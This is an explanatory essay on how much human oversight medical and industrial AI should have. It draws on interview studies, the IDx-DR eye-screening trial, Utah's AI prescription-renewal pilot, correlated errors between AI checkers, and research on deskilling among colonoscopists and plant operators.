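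### Why hospital AI remains tightly bounded

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in the United States how much freedom medical AI really has. The group included developers, people who introduce AI into hospitals, and clinicians who use it. The video interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled passages in 577 pages of transcripts, looked for connections between the labels, and stopped recruiting when new interviews produced no new categories.

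Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher called them "0% autonomous". The head of an AI start-up said society had no suitable framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong operate in a high-stakes setting without a person involved. Participants also mentioned unreliable answers, and a professor of medicine described asking a system which clinical trials a patient could join and getting four one time and none another.

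Automation sometimes saved time even when a person had to approve its actions. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The assistant cut the clinician's time from 15 minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

The participants had reasons beyond safety for keeping a person involved. Surgeons know they are "on the hook" if something goes wrong, so they have a reason to check the machine whether or not checking improves the result. Ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that fills in one form does little to help. The study therefore shows that hospitals supervise AI closely, but it can't show that this supervision makes patients safer.

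Its sample also had few ordinary clinicians. The participant list includes only two clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, and the researchers acknowledge that patients, hospital administrators and regulators had little input. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care. That may have been true of the language-model agents their participants knew, but some insulin pumps already adjusted doses without anyone approving each change.

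Clinicians elsewhere have asked for reports, which are a weaker check than approval because a system can provide them after acting. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of a system that coordinates the next steps in a patient's care, but would still want to know what it had done.

### An AI that prepares the work

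Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, tried to keep the clinician's judgement while removing much of the clerical work around it. "Digital servitude" is their name for the attention clinicians lose to scattered computer systems and repetitive tasks. Their "AI resident" is named after the junior doctors who prepare cases for a senior colleague. It would assemble low-risk work that follows a protocol and pass it to a clinician for review, with each item linked to its source.

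For the patient with low potassium, such a package might contain the last three readings, the kidney results, the current drugs and a draft order. The doctor could open the original blood test with one click. Zhai and colleagues also want "cognitive friction" at high-risk points, meaning the software should deliberately slow the clinician down. For example, it might hide its suggested dose until the doctor has entered one.

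The proposal comes from an opinion article, so its effect on workload and safety is still a guess. The comparison with a junior doctor is limited because a senior doctor can ask a resident why they left something out, and residents learn medicine partly by preparing these cases. Whoever prepares the package influences the decision by choosing what goes into it. Links to the sources help a reviewer check what the package includes, but they don't reveal relevant facts the agent left out.

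### Approval reserved for risky actions

Industry's main objection is that approval is not the same as oversight. Operators at Yokkaichi no longer approve valve settings, but they still watch the column and can switch the AI off. A doctor who approves hundreds of orders without reading them oversees very little. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from an American non-profit that assesses health technology, argues against stopping at approval because AI's full value requires progress towards supervised and fully autonomous systems.

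Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose an agent on a 30-bed ward proposes 20 actions per patient each day. At 30 seconds each, the 600 approvals would take a doctor five hours. Spending five seconds on each would reduce the total to 50 minutes, but nobody can review kidney results and a drug list in five seconds, even when alert.

Supporters of approval can respond by requiring it for fewer actions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and least meaningful as a nominal final review. On the same imaginary ward, if only one action in ten needed approval, the doctor could spend five minutes on each in the same five hours. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on kidney care, sorts actions into those an agent may carry out automatically, those a clinician must confirm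 and those the agent must escalate. The automatic group includes watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests.

Whether a decision needs human approval can depend on whether it grants or refuses something, as well as on how large its effects are. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers from using AI to decide, "wholly or partly", that treatment is unnecessary, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A qualified human reviewer must make that decision. The ban covers refusals because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

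A second paper by Liu and Liu (2026), *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, offers a more exact test for AI that acts physically on patients. A system must first be shown to be competent, but its authority also depends on how well people could recover from a plausible failure. They must be able to detect the failure, interrupt the action, and reverse or treat its effects, and the possible harm must be limited. The hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise a system that fails these criteria.

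A potassium drip can pass or fail this test, depending on where it is given. In intensive care, a heart monitor may reveal trouble early, a nurse can stop the pump, doctors have drugs that counteract high potassium, and a small bag limits the dose. On an unmonitored ward, the same drip fails because trouble may go undetected. A valve movement at Yokkaichi does well on all four criteria, because instruments show the level, interlocks can stop the process, and a mistake usually just wastes steam or makes impure product. So a person could consistently support letting a machine control the column and requiring human approval for the drip on the unmonitored ward.

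Reserving approval for risky actions has a weakness, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky. That decision is another general rule, and supporters of approval began by doubting that general rules cover every patient. A routine potassium order may become dangerous if the patient's kidneys fail overnight, and the system that sorts the orders may receive that information after the staff do. A sensible precaution would be to let any nurse or doctor put a patient back on case-by-case approval without having to justify it first. This would slow the hospital somewhat, but it would give the nurse who knew about the diluted blood sample a way to act on it.

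## The case for running some tasks without a human check

A hospital that requires human approval only for risky actions still has to decide how to handle the rest. Some developers, health officials and doctors would let machines do certain narrow tasks, such as looking for one disease in a photograph of the eye, without anyone checking each result. People would still test the machine before use, audit its results afterwards, and hold the maker or the hospital accountable for harm.

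Supporters mainly argue that a human check takes time, and that where few people are qualified to do it, patients may wait months or go without care.

A check can also make the results worse. A reviewer who corrects some of the machine's mistakes will also reverse some of its correct decisions, so the check reduces the number of errors only if:

machine's error rate × share of errors corrected > machine's success rate × share of correct results reversed

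Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's errors and wrongly reverses 1 per cent of its correct results. If the machine is right 900 times in 1,000, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds nine. If it is right 995 times, the same reviewer removes two or three errors and adds about ten. Dropping the check therefore makes sense only where the machine is very reliable. This calculation counts all errors equally, but preventing one fatal dose may justify many needless delays.

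### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it early. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or reports that the pictures aren't good enough.

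The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff took the pictures after about four hours of training, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them (87 per cent). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (90 per cent). After an adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent set in advance.

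The software still missed 25 people who needed a specialist. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next annual test may catch many such cases, and a false alarm usually leads only to an extra appointment. This is a good task to automate by Liu and Liu's test of how well people can recover from a failure. But the trial compared the software with expert graders and had no group in which a clinician reviewed the software's answers. It therefore shows that the software works well alone, but doesn't show that a human check would add errors.

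The evidence on access is more direct. In a trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either AI screening during a clinic visit or referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group. Much of the gain probably came from doing the test on the spot. A specialist reading the images remotely within minutes might have achieved the same, but few clinics have one available.

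The FDA has since authorised competing products, and American insurers have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021. Uptake was slow at first. One analysis of insurance claims found only about 15,000 uses by June 2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

### Abràmoff's argument that the maker should be liable

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, 2020) proposes that when a system runs without a human check, liability for harm caused by its output should move to its maker, as long as the clinic uses it properly and for its approved purpose. Michael Abràmoff is the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR.

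A family doctor orders the eye test because they can't read retinal images, so they can't check the answer and it would be unfair to blame them if it's wrong. The maker designed and tested the software, can improve it, and can buy insurance. Liability also gives the maker a reason not to sell a system that isn't ready. With an advisory tool, the doctor makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

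Abràmoff has a commercial interest, since doctors will more readily buy a test if somebody else carries the risk, but the company also had to pay for insurance against malpractice claims. The AMA adopted a similar position in 2019, holding that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. The proposal doesn't cover every failure, such as when a clinic doesn't book the specialist appointment after a correct referral, and compensation can't restore a patient's lost sight.

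### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to extend this approach from a test to a treatment decision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that want to try out AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions, and the pilot started in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

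A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system compares it with Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the treatment is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The system passes the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the case is complicated. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

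The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages:

| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has acted |
| All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the next stage as a check of 10 per cent of cases, which would be far less than the agreement requires. A month earlier, the company had told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first term was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

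### What the doctors' reviews found

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31 per cent of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor.

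Once the advance check ends, those 9 per cent would go straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic had a second doctor look at them, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. This test is lenient because a renewal passes even if one doctor objects. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a stronger case by reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind the five-month figures. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

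After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. This is only partly reassuring because the numbers are small. If 250 patients have no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. Later audits could also miss rare errors. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, five of them dangerously wrong, and doctors review 5 per cent. The chance of their reviewing even one of the five is less than one in four. Such an audit would show whether the system often makes errors, but to find rare, severe ones the state would also need to follow what happens to patients, for instance by checking hospital admissions.

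The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes later, so the argument for access rests on the size of the problem. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. It also points out that prescription renewals by humans are often cursory. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber.

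The comparison is fair up to a point, as the memorandum acknowledges. A pharmacist can at least talk to the patient face to face. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests, blood pressure or the doctor's concerns at the last visit. Drug Topics (2026) quoted an objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot. The eye-screening software doesn't have this problem because the photograph contains most of the evidence it needs.

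Officials tried to solve this by leaving riskier drugs off the list, including, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the original list included spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and doctors normally check potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposed extra questions and regular doctors' visits for people on three drugs that prevent blood clots. Each change makes the pilot safer but brings back some of the human work it was meant to save.

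The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it does not help defend the later stages, when that review ends.

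Doctronic's original terms of service also fell well short of Abràmoff's proposal. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Officials asked the company to drop both provisions for AI renewals, and the slides for the medical board list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same piece, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, said the courts had not yet worked out a company's responsibility for such errors.

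Mello's other worry was "scope creep", in which officials approve a low-risk use and soon allow much more. The state has since expanded the programme. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor approves them for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system acts alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The treatments are low-risk and the system can only choose from pre-approved options, so the pilot is arguably safer than letting an AI renew a blood thinner. But it lets an AI start treatment, which the Doctronic agreement explicitly ruled out.

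### What runs in a "dark" factory

Some manufacturers run "dark" or "lights-out" factories, where production can continue with nobody on the floor. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run parts of its plant near Mount Fuji this way since the early 2000s, for up to 30 days at a time. In 2024, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can run around the clock without production workers.

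These factories automate repeated work on standard products, such as machining, assembly, moving parts and inspecting them by camera. People still maintain and repair the machines, set them up for new products and investigate unusual defects. Greg Jackson, who runs the British energy company Octopus, told the *Telegraph* in 2025 about a Chinese phone factory where nobody worked on production and a small number of people made sure the plant was working. Hosts choose what visitors see, but his description fits the technology. Chemical plants also keep some staff, such as those in the control room at Yokkaichi.

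Although their floors are unstaffed, most dark factories still seem to use supervision by exception, in which technicians elsewhere respond to alarms. People no longer routinely check each item.

Factories can run tasks without a human check more safely than hospitals can because they can audit their work before it affects anyone. A plant can test a sample from each batch, hold the batch until the results arrive, and scrap it if the sample fails. When a clinic audits last month's prescriptions, patients have already taken the drugs.

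### Machines that check machines

If people add little by checking a machine, another machine might check it better. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) asks why oversight must be human if AI outperforms people at the task. Writing from the viewpoint of operations management, Salgado-Criado recommends giving oversight to people or AI, whichever is better on speed, reliability, cost and precision, and combining them where neither is better on all four. A fixed program may also be more predictable than a tired or badly trained supervisor.

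Salgado-Criado also responds to the worry that nobody would be accountable. When a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be responsible, even though nobody decided to move the lift at that moment. This comparison supports Abràmoff's view that accountability can rest with whoever builds and maintains a system. The comparison is less reassuring about safety, because engineers understand lift failures much better than language model failures.

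However, two AIs may make the same mistake. Suppose one AI makes an error in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and a second AI caught nine errors in ten when its makers tested it on unrelated mistakes. If the two AIs' failures are unrelated, only one error per 1,000 cases gets through. But if half of the first AI's errors come from a weakness that the second shares, the second will miss all five of those and about half an error from the rest, so about 5.5 errors get through.

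Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that buying the checker from another supplier isn't enough to avoid shared errors.

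Doctronic's agreement with Utah includes a machine check of this type, in which a language model reviews every conversation with a patient. It could detect that the first system didn't ask about allergies. But if the patient doesn't mention their kidney disease, neither model will have that information. The interlocks at Yokkaichi largely avoid this problem because they have their own sensors. An equivalent for prescriptions would be a program that looks up the patient's latest blood tests and blocks a renewal if they are missing or abnormal.

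At some point people also have to test the checker themselves, because a third AI assigned to check it would need checking too. They could add renewals they know are bad to the queue and count how many the checker catches, or compare its verdicts with what later happened to patients. This takes much less work than approving every case, but it needs people who can recognise a bad renewal.

### Patients with no one to appeal to

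The case for removing the human check holds only if somebody has decided to remove it, tested the machine for use on its own and accepted responsibility. Brown and Yamoah (2026) warn in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that patients may be left "without recourse" where review is missing "by design or by default". They mean that a patient may not know an AI made the decision and may have no way to have a person review it.

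Skipping human review by default is worse than deliberately running a system without it. Suppose a company sells a system as an aid for doctors, but the clinic is so busy that staff act on its results without reading them. Nobody has tested the system for use without a doctor's check. If it harms a patient, the maker can reply that a doctor was supposed to check the result, though the doctor may never have seen it. Abràmoff's proposal doesn't help this patient, because it makes the maker liable only for a system sold as autonomous and used that way.

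A deliberate decision doesn't guarantee recourse either. Brown and Yamoah describe software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and is designed for places with no trained readers. If it wrongly clears a patient, they may go home untreated and infect others without ever learning that a machine read the X-ray. In Zambia, validation studies found that AI could screen well for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis, but Brown and Yamoah found no formal way for patients to ask a clinician to verify the result.

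Supporters of autonomous screening can fairly reply that many of these patients would otherwise have had no reading at all. But a clinic can tell patients about the AI and let them question its answer without having a radiologist read every X-ray. It could keep a radiologist available for patients who ask and for those whose symptoms don't match the result. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has several such protections. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and they keep their right to sue.

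## The case for keeping people practised in the work

All the arrangements described so far rely on people who know the work. Operators at Yokkaichi must judge when to switch off the AI, doctors must recognise a dangerous dose of potassium, and auditors in Utah must spot a bad prescription renewal. Most of them learned this by turning valves, treating patients and writing prescriptions themselves. Some engineers and clinicians warn that this knowledge fades once a machine does the work, so they want people to keep doing part of it.

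An operator who stops adjusting valves may soon be unable to take over when the AI fails. Later, the plant may also run short of people who can set sensible objectives. For example, somebody has to decide how much drift in a column's liquid level to accept to save a unit of steam, and that is hard without knowing what drift does to a real column.

### What operators lose by watching

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument about deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. If a practised operator has to raise the syrup tank from 66 to 70 °C by hand, they open the steam valve by about the right amount and ease it back before the tank reaches 70. A beginner opens it too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings around the target. Bainbridge cited studies that found this difference among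 process operators, and argued that unused skills decay, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control. A veteran who has spent years watching a machine may therefore handle the valve like a beginner.

Rusty operators also find it harder to diagnose faults. If the temperature swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the valve setting. Correcting their own mistakes adds to their workload. They have usually taken over because something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal running.

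Operators also need to know how the process behaves to work out what to do in a situation nobody planned for. According to Bainbridge, people build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because trainees who haven't worked with the process understand little of the theory and soon forget it.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to see what the process was doing, so that by the start of the shift they had some idea of what would happen next and how they would respond. Someone who has only been watching an automatic plant and must suddenly act within a minute has far less information to act on.

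These losses can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automatic plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Skill matters to the operators, too. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Operators who know they can take over have some confidence in their position. Bainbridge thought that without this confidence, the job is very boring but very responsible, and gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

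### Practice by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This keeps up their manual skill and, for a while, gives them a fresh sense of the plant's state. But a plant that automated a task to save steam will use more steam during the practice. Bainbridge expected some readers to find the idea laughable and said that anyone who did would have to provide simulators instead.

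Some skills need a more realistic simulator than others. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but trainees need a realistic one, which costs more, to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for teaching trainees to recognise some faults that show up in steady readings. If a fault shows only in the way readings change, trainees need a simulation whose readings change over time.

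Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave in a failure they can predict but have never seen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong, rather than a set response to each fault. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence.

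As automation improves, operators need more training because they step in less often and so get less practice on the job. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training. Managers will probably find this spending hard to defend, because operators may go years without using what they learned. But Barry Strauch, retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) that a lack of occasional manual control had played a role in an aviation accident.

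Later tests on pilots suggest that some skills last better than Bainbridge feared. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they need to practise diagnosing faults more than turning valves.

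### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and mark suspicious spots. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

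Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in November and December 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

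Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. The software therefore seemed to help when compared only with the surrounding AI-free days, but the doctors had apparently done at least as well before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect earlier trials of such software. If the doctors in those trials also did worse than usual whenever the AI was off, the trials exaggerated its benefit.

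The study had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Those examined without AI were slightly younger than before, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

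The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Their rates dropped by about 8 and 12 points, and those at the other two by less than 4. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones of most concern for cancer, hardly changed.

Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI to help them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could carry over to days without it. Doctors could probably correct a lapse of attention faster than they could relearn a skill, but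 a patient whose adenoma they miss faces the same risk either way.

### Results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI altogether. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

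| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. The less experienced group's apparent gain from the first phase to the last almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the colonoscopies, so the AI doesn't seem to have taught them much either. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

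The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the AI is gone, which is reassuring for a hospital that decides to give up its AI. A hospital whose AI suddenly fails is closer to the Polish case, because its doctors were relying on the software until then.

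A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates kept improving. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI.

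Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different concern from the same data. In two matched groups of 2,356 patients, the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers said that the numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, were not the kind AI helps to find. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

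*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The researchers who ran that study have since said that they designed it to generate hypotheses and that the next step is rigorous trials. For now, it is reasonable to expect some doctors to do worse when their AI is suddenly unavailable, but nobody has shown that they permanently lose the skill.

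### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The veterans in these studies had learned to find adenomas long before AI arrived. A trainee who starts with AI may never learn, a problem that *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls "upskilling inhibition". If the software keeps supplying the answers, trainees get fewer chances to work through hard cases and develop confidence in their own judgement. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches, described using AI to keep up with changing facts. Bedard already had a firm grasp of what doctors do, but worried about students and residents who lacked it.

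The Norwegian trial doesn't settle this, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, in programming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted a random half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it. The trial covered only one short task, though, and people who use AI for months may learn differently.

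Lenharo also reported a case of skills slowly decaying, as Bainbridge had described. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had relied for more than ten years on automated software that did not use AI. After losing the software, the accountants could not remember how to do several routine tasks.

### How hospitals try to preserve skills

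In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals have begun adding safeguards meant to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

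Other proposals came in letters about the Polish study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation", arguing that when AI helps detect adenomas, a doctor may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommended scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of doctors' results with and without AI. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov asked for AI-off sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees.

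AI-off practice is much like Bainbridge's hands-on period, but in hospitals it can put patients at risk. An hour of manual control at a distillation column wastes some steam. If the AI helps, a morning without it in a colonoscopy unit means a few patients go home with adenomas the doctor would otherwise have found. Patients could reasonably expect the hospital to ask them first. Practice on recorded videos would avoid this problem, but doctors wouldn't practise handling the camera.

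Audits would also need a lot of data. To detect a fall from 28 to 22 per cent in one doctor, by the usual statistical standards, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies done without AI before the fall and another 800 after it. A doctor who does 500 a year and switches the AI off for one in ten would take 16 years to complete the second 800. Pooling the results of twenty such doctors would give an answer within a year, but would not show which of them had got worse. Test videos containing known adenomas would give a quicker answer for each doctor.

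No one has yet shown that any of these measures works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Toyota's manual workspaces

Less evidence of this kind comes from factories. The studies Bainbridge cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow people after they stopped practising. In a 2014 laboratory study, Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught people to start up a simulated plant and found that refresher sessions helped them remember the procedure. Their participants had only just learned the task, so the result may not apply to an operator with 20 years in a control room.

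The best-known industrial example is Toyota. Bloomberg reported in April 2014 that over the previous three years the carmaker had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people did by hand what machines could do. Mitsuru Kawai, who had been with the company for half a century, led the effort. He wanted younger workers to understand how to make a part from scratch, which they could not learn by pressing buttons. In the forging shop of the Honsha plant, workers turned and hammered hot metal into crankshafts, a job that is normally automated.

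Toyota kept its robots and used what the workers learned to improve the automatic lines. According to Bloomberg, the Honsha plant cut material waste in crankshaft production by about 10 per cent and shortened the production line by 96 per cent over three years. Kawai reasoned that people can master a machine only if they know enough to teach it.

These figures come from one company and cover one shop. Toyota is famous for constantly improving its production lines, so some of the gain might have come anyway. The report also gave no evidence on whether the workers could take over from a failed machine. The example does support the argument about objectives, because people who had shaped a crankshaft themselves were in a good position to notice that the machines used more metal and more steps than the job required. Supervisors who had known only the automatic line might have kept aiming for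 more crankshafts an hour.

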